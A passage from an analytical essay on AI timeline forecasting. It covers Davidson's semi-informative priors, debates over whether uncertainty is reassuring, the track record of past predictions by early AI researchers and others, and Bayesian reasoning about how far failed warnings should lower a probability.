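Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak. The first class seems most relevant to him, but his eleven examples are all successes, which he tried to allow for in the cautious figure. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, which implies a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years of trying.

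With this starting point, the formula for the chance by 2036 becomes 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%. The 64 failed years now matter much less. They lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, while under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1/2 to 1/66. The starting date also matters less. With the count extended to the end of 2025, the four dates from 1650 to 2000 give chances between 1.5% and 3% for the next ten years, compared with 2.6% to 27% under Laplace's rule.

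This result weakens a common argument for long timelines, that researchers have failed for decades, so success must still be far off. Those failures should change the forecast of someone who expected AGI quickly much more than that of someone who expected it to take centuries, because the second person never expected success by now. In Davidson's framework, a probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% comes mainly from believing at the outset that AGI would be very hard.

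### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. In a second version of the calculation, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, so a faster-growing field has more trials each year. Davidson took 4.3% a year, the United States average from 1930 to 2014, as typical growth for research. For AI he used 11%, based on the growth in published papers. The chance of AGI by 2036 then rises from about 4% to 8%.

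In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation yet used to develop a single AI system. To compare this with research effort, Davidson assumed that doubling the total research to date is equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He took that ratio from an OpenAI analysis of image recognition. Over seven years in which total research roughly doubled, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 44, or about five and a half doublings.

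The answer also depends on future spending. The largest training run in 2020, for the language model GPT-3, cost around $4.6 million. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if the most expensive run by then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Treating one doubling of research as equal to one doubling of computation raises these figures to 13% and 22%. After adding rough estimates of the computation behind human learning and biological evolution, and starting some of the calculations from a later date, Davidson put the chance at 15% for trials defined by computation.

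He then combined the versions, initially giving 30% of the weight each to calendar years, researchers and computation, and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He chose these weights by intuition, then adjusted them for how strongly each version had predicted success before 2020. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* gives the central estimates for the probability of AGI as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Davidson considered anything from 1% to 18% by 2036 reasonable.

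These figures describe a very wide forecast with a small near-term chance. A lognormal that matches the first and last of them has a median of almost 900 years and a σ of about 2.9, which is wider than any forecast in the first table. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance within five years, while Davidson's model reaches that figure for AGI only in 2100. Both stress their uncertainty. The difference comes from their medians, and Ord's median reflects evidence about recent AI progress that Davidson deliberately excluded.

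### What has changed since 2021

Davidson's data end in 2020, so his 8% estimate is out of date. He also calculated that the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 4.6% if it has not arrived by 2025. That year has passed, so 4.6% is the better starting point unless existing systems already meet his definition of AGI. The 4.6% figure still depends on his forecasts of how fast the number of researchers and the amount of computation would grow.

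Growth in computation can change the result a good deal. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. If spending on the largest run also rose to $100 million, the run would use about 2,000 times as much computation, which is 3.3 tenfold increases. Spending $100 billion would make it 6.3 tenfold increases. He put the chance of AGI at 7% in the first case and 13% in the second, so each tenfold increase adds about two percentage points.

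The chance of AGI in a given year therefore depends on how fast the largest runs grow. Between 2012 and 2018, spending on them rose more than tenfold every two years. If the largest run keeps growing tenfold every two years, the chance of AGI is about one percentage point a year. If tenfold growth takes ten years, the chance is about 0.2 points a year.

Past growth in computation that failed to produce AGI lowers the later chances only slightly, because Davidson's starting point already allows for a very large amount of computation and about 18 tenfold increases had already failed between 1956 and 2020. If the largest run grows a thousandfold in five years and AGI does not arrive, the next tenfold increase still has about a 2% chance of producing it. The chance of AGI over the following five years is then about 6% if growth continues at the same pace, but the chance from computation drops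 almost to zero if growth stops because nobody can afford larger runs.

On this way of counting, a rapid build-up of computing power raises the chance of AGI mostly while the build-up lasts. Anyone applying the method today should replace Davidson's forecasts with what companies have built and a realistic estimate of how much more they can build.

### Objections to counting trials

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* includes the objection that the rule treats trials as independent, although better technology presumably makes AGI more likely over time. Under Laplace's rule, and in Davidson's basic model, each failed trial lowers the estimated chance that the next one will succeed. That may suit a search in which nobody can tell whether they are getting closer, but it suits engineering projects less well.

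Davidson tested this by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements. The yearly chance then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines. When he held fixed the chance of success in the first 100 years, requiring two achievements raised the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%. The change is small because the model includes no information about how many achievements are still missing.

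A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the approach useless, arguing that nobody can say what the "first trial" of AI research was or give it a sensible probability. Davidson defends the trials as only a convenient way to construct a distribution over the total effort AGI will take. His central estimate implies roughly a 25% chance of success in the first century, and a reader can judge whether that is reasonable without accepting the idea of a first trial.

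A more serious limitation is that the model includes no information about how good AI systems are. Davidson wrote in 2021 that this made its near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The same omission would make the figures too low once systems came close. Given only that AGI did not arrive in 2025, the model would produce the same forecast whether the best AI that year could barely write a sentence or could do most of a programmer's job.

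For that reason, the figure is best used as a prior. Epoch AI's review of published timelines compared it with Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, an inside-view forecast built on trends in computation. The review's figures, which are partly interpolated, give 6% by 2030 for Davidson's method and 8% for Cotra's, rising to 11% and 47% by 2050. In these forecasts from the early 2020s, leaving out the details of AI made little difference to the probability by 2030 but a very large difference by 2050.

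### Whether ignorance is reassuring

Some people treat the fact that nobody knows what will happen as a reason not to worry. The same reasoning appears in the best-known exchange on the subject, which is about how dangerous AI is rather than when it will arrive. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of the printing press or fossil fuels and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely.

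In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls this reasoning the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He says that people made the same mistake about timelines for years, concluding that advanced AI would not arrive soon because they didn't know when it would arrive.

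Cowen's argument is better than this summary suggests. He expects AI to be a major, disruptive technology, and he has funded work on making it safe. He also argues that people find it easier to imagine destruction than the many adjustments by which a society copes with a new technology, so they become more pessimistic the longer they think about the future from scratch. A long chain of argument may therefore persuade people without being reliable, which is a sound reason to be less confident in any detailed story about how AI will go.

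A wide forecast can make every individual year unlikely without making a broad outcome unlikely, because the probability of a broad outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it could happen. Under the lognormal forecast with a median of 12 years and a σ of 1.08, transformative AI has at most about a 6% chance of arriving in any single year, but a 43% chance of arriving within ten years.

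Alexander makes a similar point by imagining a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. One can list a hundred things the aliens might do, such as trade with us, study us or try to convert us to their religion, and only one of them is killing everyone. The chance that they kill everyone need not be 1%, because the outcomes may not be equally likely. Adding more harmless outcomes to the list would lower that estimate even if no one had learned anything new about the aliens.

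Alexander also considers whether Cowen could appeal to a base rate. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none has wiped out humanity. But on about a dozen occasions, by his count, a species of human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the new species replaced the old. The first reference class gives a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%, so someone who relies on either needs a reason to think that AI belongs in it.

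Alexander's own rule, that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance, also has problems when applied to timelines. It gives 50% for AGI within five years and 50% for AGI within ten, which leaves no chance for the second five years. Extending it to 100 years would leave no chance for any date between 5 and 100 years from now. A person who knows nothing about a date must decide how to divide up the possibilities before giving a probability, whether they are worried or calm.

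Cowen's strongest argument, which does not depend on extinction being unlikely, is that the stable world of recent decades is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep it. Slowing AI down would have dangers of its own, such as losing America's lead over China or lacking AI's help with other threats. A delay that removed three percentage points of risk from AI but added five from elsewhere would be a mistake, even if AI were very dangerous. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, on the blog For Our Posterity, accepts that society is "taking the plunge" and argues for concentrating on technical work to make it safer.

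But comparing the dangers of going ahead with the dangers of delay requires estimates of both, and radical agnosticism rules those out. Yet Cowen himself forecasts that the benefits of AI will considerably outweigh the harms. He could defend this with the outside-view argument that earlier technologies turned out well, but he would have to explain why AI should resemble the printing press more than it resembles a new and more intelligent species.

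## The record of predictions that something extraordinary is near

A sceptic who cites the record against transformative AI needs a list of past predictions with their deadlines and outcomes. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium, gives part of such a list. It traces the recurring belief that technology is about to destroy civilisation from the end of the First World War to present fears about AI. Landau-Taylor thinks people typically lose interest in an apocalypse if it hasn't arrived within twenty or thirty years. But he doesn't count the predictions, and few of those he describes had a firm deadline, so most of the dated cases come from other sources.

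### Predicted upheavals outside AI

William Miller, an American Baptist preacher, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by March 1844. When that didn't happen, many of his followers settled on 22 October 1844, and were wrong again. Landau-Taylor leaves religious movements like Miller's off his list in Palladium because they expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, while he is interested in destruction by technology. A critic of AI forecasts could still include them, since some people expect a utopia from AI too. But AI forecasters can point to machines that already do part of what they predict, while Miller argued from a text alone.

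Between the world wars, many politicians expected bombers to end civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned Parliament of a coming war in which "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be". War came seven years later and bombers destroyed cities, but European civilisation survived. According to Palladium, the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the 17th century.

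In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death during the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. Famines in that decade killed far fewer people, and food is now much more plentiful than when he wrote. His forecast is one of the clearest failures because he gave a number and a date and attached no conditions.

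Molecular nanotechnology would consist of machines that build objects atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in the 1980s, and some people feared that self-copying machines would consume every living thing. When Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected the technology by 2010. It had not arrived by then, and Drexler's programme had lost most of its momentum.

Only the nanotechnology forecast concerned the arrival of a new technology. Bombers already existed in 1932, and the world's population was already growing fast in 1968, so Baldwin and Ehrlich were wrong about the effects. A forecast of transformative AI can be wrong about either the technology's arrival or its effects.

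### What the first AI researchers predicted

The best-known early AI forecasts come from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field. Their paper *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) published an address that Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints its four predictions. Simon and Newell predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that in the same period a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics found beautiful, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

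The chess prediction is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the address instead of 10. Whether the music prediction came true depends on which critics one asks, and Simon said in the address that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions interesting. His prediction closest to AGI, that machines would handle every kind of problem that people do, can't be scored because he dated it only to "a visible future".

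In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, read the sentence in context and doubted that Simon meant human-level AI. A few lines later, Simon predicted that people would keep an advantage in work on rough terrain, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

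But Simon meant comparative advantage. A manager who types faster than her secretary may still leave the typing to him because her time is worth more elsewhere, and people could likewise keep jobs that machines were able to do. Simon distinguished what machines would be able to do from what it would be economical to have them do. His claim about capability had failed by 1980, but *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) found that his picture of work in 1985 had held up remarkably well.

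The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years, if anyone built one within a century. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over scientific research and cause an explosion of progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His best guess was thus further away in 1970 (24 years) than in 1962 (16 years).

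Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, his deadline was 1997.

Minsky may not have made his most famous forecast. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted him as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Other researchers told Darrach that this was too hopeful and that they needed 15 years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal.

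Muehlhauser found several reasons to distrust the article. Darrach described watching a robot roll down a corridor at about four miles an hour, but Bert Raphael, who helped lead the project, recalled that the team never demonstrated the robot for Darrach. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said that in those days he had expected AI to take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest printed record of that view Muehlhauser could find was from 1981, after the early optimism had collapsed.

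Some later forecasters reasoned from computing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the processing power of a human brain by 2010. Computers reached the speed he had specified by then but did not have human intelligence. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, although Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still ahead.

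| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer becomes world chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Good, 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any human work | 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines take over scientific research | 1978 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI substantially solved | About 1997 | Missed |
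| Good, 1970 | Machine far more intelligent than any person | 1984–2004 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputer as powerful as a brain | 2010 | Speed reached, without human intelligence |
| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed |

All of these forecasts had deadlines at least ten years away, and most had deadlines 15 to 30 years away. The only forecast from this period with a much nearer deadline is the quotation that Minsky denied. The early history of AI is therefore good evidence that prominent researchers underestimated a hard problem over decades. But it contains very few predictions of human-level AI within two or three years, the kind that the track-record claim is mainly about.

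### How widely researchers shared the optimism

Quotations from a few famous people don't show what the rest of the field believed. Muehlhauser read several histories of AI, looked up the original sources of many forecasts, and concluded that the optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some researchers of that time thought the principles behind great chess would turn out to underlie all intelligence, and some expected to learn within a few years how people think.

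Others were unconvinced. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that his picture of computers was almost completely false. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

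A 1972 survey gives a better picture of ordinary opinion. The AI researcher Donald Michie reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. Nearly three quarters therefore put human-level AI more than 20 years away. But computers still did not match adults across the board in 2022, so even the 20-to-50-year forecasts were too early, as were about 59% of the forecasts overall.

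After 1973 the public forecasts nearly stopped. In the early 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task, but Muehlhauser found that the excitement was mostly about commercial uses. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, when a panel of senior scientists warned colleagues that inflated expectations could end in disaster.

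In this history, AI researchers made one burst of bold forecasts, in the 1960s, contrary to the common story that they have promised human-level AI in every decade and failed each time. Many became more cautious when those forecasts failed, so a reader who discounts a later forecast because of the 1960s may be repeating a correction that the forecaster has already made.

Muehlhauser tried to work out whether he would have believed the optimists at the time, rather than propose a size for the correction. He thought he might well have believed them if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours of serious study, he thought he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI methods that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. He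 admits that he can't read Dreyfus without hindsight. Still, his exercise suggests that a careful outsider could have found specific faults in the early forecasts before they failed.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to study AI predictions using data instead of anecdotes. Their data came from two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

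Armstrong reduced every forecast to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster attached a 50% chance, or the median date from a group of experts. He left the dates unchanged for forecasts of only partial AI or only superintelligent AI because he found about equally many of each. He had to guess whether phrases such as "during this century" meant a range or a deadline.

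The dates varied widely, and gaps of 50 years between forecasts were common. But 34 of the 95 dates (36%) fell 16 to 25 years after the forecast. (The paper's summary gives the cluster as 15 to 25 years.) A popular explanation is that a date about 20 years away makes a forecaster's work seem relevant, with little risk of her being proved wrong during her career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster among experts only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

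Armstrong and Sotala also found no support for the Maes-Garreau law, a popular theory that people predict AI for about the time they expect to die, so that it might save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the expected death. If the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly over 60 years, about 17% would fall in that ten-year window by chance.

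The study's most quoted result is that experts forecast like everyone else. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) fell in the 16-to-25-year range. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, later traced this comparison to a spreadsheet error. The column used to identify experts actually recorded whether the argument for a prediction relied on expert authority. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. The predictions as a whole still cluster in that range, but the comparison does not show that experts and non-experts forecast alike.

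Armstrong and Sotala also noted an "uncanny similarity" between all these forecasts and the 15 that had already failed. Those 15 were bound to be mostly short forecasts, because a 50-year forecast could have failed by 2012 only if someone had made it before 1963. A similar waiting time also does not make two forecasts equally bad, since people who said "20 years" in 1960 and in 2010 were basing their forecasts on very different machines.

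Muehlhauser had further doubts about the collection. He sorted the 65 forecasts in the version he examined into 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close group of futurists who met through mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. Those numbers add up to 75, but he also wrote that the named groups make up about 70% of the collection, which fits a total of 65. With either total, much of the collection came from one social circle. The people who assembled it belonged to the same circle, and he thought that searchers from the machine learning community might have found quite different forecasts. He also found forecasts missing from the collection and warned against drawing strong conclusions from its patterns.

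More basically, the study is limited evidence for the track-record claim because it records how far ahead people placed human-level AI, and only 15 of its forecasts had come due. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any AI timeline, which is the uncertainty claim; they did not conclude that AI was far away.

They also expected experts to forecast AI badly, because AI forecasters don't get prompt feedback. Forecasts based on computing power have the further problem of treating AI as a matter of steady work. Engineers can often estimate how long such work will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will have the idea that solves a famous problem. Moravec's forecast fits this account, since the computing power arrived on time but the necessary ideas were still missing.

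### Gaps and distortions in the record

The record of past predictions can be biased because writers remember some and forget others. Suppose people make 100 predictions of an upheaval, and 10 come true. If later writers repeat 45 of the 90 failures because they are funny, but only one of the 10 successes because the others soon seem obvious, the recorded success rate will be about 2% instead of 10%. If writers instead tended to celebrate visionaries, the record would overstate the success rate.

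Retelling also makes failed predictions look worse. American Heritage (2001) credits Minsky with saying that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". In Darrach's article, Minsky gives no date and says that if computers took control, they might keep people as pets if people were lucky. American Heritage also dates Simon's 1960 sentence to around 1967 and changes "within twenty years" to a deadline of 1985. A count of failures based on such retellings would include some predictions that nobody made in that form.

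Few of the old forecasts came with probabilities. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" by the end of the century, but Simon and Newell stated their predictions without qualification, and respondents to the 1972 survey were apparently not asked how confident they were. Forecasters who had doubts but left them out are partly to blame when readers score them as having been certain.

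Vagueness can also make the record look better than it should. Landau-Taylor observes in Palladium that careful thinkers tend to describe a catastrophe as possible, while activists, journalists and novelists say it will happen soon. When the catastrophe doesn't come on time, no one can disprove what the thinkers said, although many of them lent their authority to the popular version. A count that included only signed and dated forecasts would miss such failures.

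Nobody could survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so anyone who looks back at such predictions will find that all of them failed, whether the people who made them were foolish or had good reasons and were lucky. This bias in the record applies only to predictions of extinction. Many people would have survived the famine Ehrlich predicted and could have confirmed it, and the arrival of human-level AI in 1978 would have been obvious.

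Some warnings fail to come true because people act on them. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth* warned that industrial waste could poison the world. Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium, counts this among the failed prophecies, but also describes in the same passage how rich countries made industry clean up during the 1970s and how manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Similarly, programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year, so the quiet start of 2000 doesn't show that the warnings were foolish.

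Ehrlich can't use this defence, because he said that no programme begun at that point could prevent the famines. The AI pioneers can't use it either. Simon and Minsky were trying to build what they predicted, and the governments that cut AI funding in the 1970s did so because the research had disappointed them, after most of the bold forecasts had been made.

### Extraordinary things that people dismissed

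A fair record would also include confident predictions that something extraordinary was far away. A well-known example appears in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website that warns about smarter-than-human AI. In October 1903 *The New York Times* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". The Wright brothers flew two months and eight days later, on 17 December.

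The newspaper had reasons for its scorn. Other inventors had failed for years, and Samuel Langley's government-funded aircraft had crashed into the Potomac River two days before the article appeared. The writer also compared the inventors' task with the evolution of wings in birds, which had taken thousands of years. The past failures proved a poor guide because the Wrights had solved problems of control that defeated their predecessors, and few people knew it.

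Famous dismissals also get exaggerated as people retell them. If Anyone Builds It says that Wilbur Wright predicted powered flight would take a thousand years, but it cites no source. In a 1908 speech, Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903, so even the fifty-year estimate was 25 times too long, a proportionally larger error than Simon and Newell's fourfold error about chess.

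Nuclear energy followed a similar course. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Scientists in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

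In this case someone also predicted the extraordinary event correctly. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after reading about Rutherford's remark. In 1939 he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, saying that a chain reaction in uranium could almost certainly be achieved in the immediate future. It took about three years. Szilard knew that the technology was close but, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out, he could not have known that the first bomb would be ready in six years.

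Szilard later contributed to the failed predictions too. In 1950 he drew attention to the cobalt bomb, a weapon designed to spread long-lasting radiation, and many people came to fear that a nuclear war would make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to Palladium, nobody ever built one, and the weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the Earth. Citing only his letter or only the cobalt bomb would give a misleading impression of his judgement.

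Flight and nuclear energy both arrived soon after respected people had dismissed them, but these cases don't show how often that happens. For every expert who was wrong, as Rutherford was about nuclear energy, there may have been hundreds who correctly dismissed a perpetual motion machine or a miracle cure, and writers have little reason to repeat those stories.

Nobody seems to have counted hopeful and dismissive predictions on equal terms. That would require choosing a set of forecasts without knowing how they turned out, such as every dated forecast in a few scientific journals over several decades, and scoring "not for fifty years" by the same rules as "within ten years". Tetlock and his colleagues did something like this for the spread of nuclear weapons, scoring every country on their list and not only those that built a bomb. The 1972 survey comes closest for AI because it includes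 cautious answers as well as bold ones, but it covers one group of people in a single year.

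## How far a bad record should lower a probability

Suppose someone compiled a fair list of predictions that an upheaval was near, and nearly all of them had failed. Readers would tend to treat two conclusions as one. The first is that the forecasters seem so unreliable that another prediction from them means little. The second is that upheavals seldom happen when someone expects them.

Unreliable forecasters are usually a reason to ignore a forecast and keep one's earlier estimate, while a low base rate is a reason to start with a low estimate. For example, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is poor evidence of fire, but its ringing doesn't make a fire less likely than it was before. One has to count fires to learn how rare they are.

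### What an alarm is worth as testimony

Under Bayes' rule, an alarm should multiply the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the alarm is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving within three years, or odds of 1 to 19, before hearing any alarm. She thinks people would raise the alarm in 90% of cases where an upheaval was that close and in 45% of cases where it was not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so an alarm raises her odds to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5%.

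On these numbers, the record of warnings would be terrible. In 2,000 such situations, 100 upheavals would occur, and people would warn of 90 of them. They would also raise 855 false alarms in the other 1,900 cases. About nine in ten alarms would be false, yet each would still justify roughly doubling one's estimate. The absence of an alarm would also be evidence, since an upheaval would then follow only about 1% of the time.

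A critic who points out that most alarms were false therefore hasn't shown that alarms are worthless as evidence. They are worthless only if they are equally common whether or not something is coming, and a list of past alarms can't show this because it leaves out the times when nobody raised one. In that case, the reader's probability would stay at 5%. It would fall below 5% only if alarms were more common when nothing is coming. If the two frequencies in the example were swapped, it would fall to 2.6%.

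That could happen if companies close to a breakthrough kept it secret while companies short of money announced one. But a critic would need evidence that this happens with AI forecasts, and a list of failed forecasts doesn't provide it.

Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium offers some evidence that alarms have little to do with real danger. He writes that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply. On his account, the public did not fear such an apocalypse during the first century of industrialisation, and then the shock of the First World War made the fear almost universal. When people stopped worrying that nuclear fallout would poison the whole planet, they began to worry about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun. If people look for a new mechanism whenever an old one loses credibility, the likelihood ratio may be close to 1.

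Even then, the reader would keep her prior rather than lower it. Landau-Taylor himself says that people should assess each prediction's reasoning separately from the general pattern. His cases also can't show how often people raise the alarm before technology causes civilisation to collapse, because no such collapse has ever happened.

The ratio also depends on who raises the alarm. In 2008 a resident of Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for fear that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had examined the possibility and found no danger. The alarm would have deserved much more attention if physicists had raised it. If specialists warn of 60% of real dangers and 10% of imaginary ones, their warning raises the probability that a danger is real from 5% to 24%.

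Some of the boldest AI forecasts come from people who build the systems and know them well. But these people also profit if investors believe powerful AI is near, which makes false alarms more common and lowers the ratio.

### Warnings that fail before they come true

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but he takes it and is fine. She gives the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg, and both doses are harmless. The patient decides she is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said only that the earlier doses might kill him. The danger grew with each dose, even though her record seemed to get worse.

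Alexander applies this to fears that sending new weapons to Ukraine would provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. Suppose each delivery has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear attack under one theory and no chance under another, and a reader finds the two theories equally plausible. After three deliveries without a nuclear attack, the first theory is still 48.5% likely.

The same calculation works for predictions of an upheaval. In the table below, a reader starts undecided between a forecaster who gives a fixed chance of an upheaval in every three-year period and a sceptic who gives no chance. The last three columns show how likely the forecaster is to be right after some periods have passed without one.

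| Forecaster's chance for each period | After 1 quiet period | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 48% | 45% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | Almost zero |

Three failed predictions are strong evidence against the judgement of a forecaster who was 90% sure of each, but only weak evidence against one who gave each a 10% chance. Simon and Newell gave no probabilities but sounded certain, so their failed predictions are strong evidence against their judgement. They are much weaker evidence against someone who now gives transformative AI a 10% chance within three years.

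Alexander accepts that failed warnings sometimes discredit the person who made them. His example is Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. The risk doesn't rise from one election to the next, so her failed warnings aren't a sign that danger is approaching. If a reader thinks the risk is 0.00001%, Penny thinks it is 90%, and he trusts her judgement as much as his own, he should put it at 45%. After three elections without a dictatorship, his estimate should fall to 0.09%.

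Alexander thinks AI is more like the drug. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, argued that people had feared each larger generation of AI systems and had been wrong every time. Alexander replies that AI will presumably become dangerous at some level of ability and nobody knows which, so it makes sense to keep checking. People can also call for a system to be tested without predicting that it will be dangerous.

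This is a good defence of people who warn of a danger while giving it a low probability. It is a weaker defence of short timelines, because something can be inevitable and still be a century away. It also assumes that the danger grows as AI advances, which a critic may dispute.

A failed prediction can raise or lower the probability that an event will happen soon, depending on how the forecast spreads its probability over time. Suppose someone is 90% sure that transformative AI will arrive within 40 years, with every year equally likely, and thinks that otherwise it will never arrive. She gives it a 9% chance of arriving in the first four years. If 36 years pass without it, the chance that it will ever arrive falls from 90% to 47%, but the chance that it will arrive in the next four years is now also 47%. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, every failure lowers the chance for the next period.

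### The base rate of predicted events

The other conclusion from a bad record is that the predicted events themselves are rare. Suppose a researcher collected 30 comparable predictions that something extraordinary would happen within three years, and none had come true. Under Laplace's rule, the next such prediction would have a (0 + 1)/(30 + 2) = 1/32 chance of coming true, or about 3%. The count is invented because nobody seems to have made such a list.

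The 3% depends partly on the one imaginary success and one imaginary failure that Laplace's rule adds to the record. Adding half of each, another common choice, gives 1.6%. If every prediction had a 10% chance of coming true, all 30 would fail only about 4% of the time. If each had a 5% chance, all 30 would fail about 21% of the time. A record like this would therefore be substantial evidence against giving such predictions a 10% chance, which is what Ord gives transformative AI within three years, but only weak evidence against giving them 5%.

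The base rate already accounts for the prediction, because only predicted events are on the list. A reader who accepts 3% therefore shouldn't double it when she hears the prediction. If she still thinks such predictions have a likelihood ratio of 2, her probability before hearing one should have been about 1.6% rather than 5%. So the base rate can justify a lower probability even if she was right about the forecasters' reliability.

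### Which predictions to count

The 3% estimate also depends on what goes on the list. If the 30 predictions were about ten events, with three people predicting each, they amount to only ten trials, and the estimate rises to 1/12, or 8%. Adding 300 failed predictions of the Second Coming to the original 30 gives an estimate of 1/332, or 0.3%, even though the added predictions contain very little information about technology.

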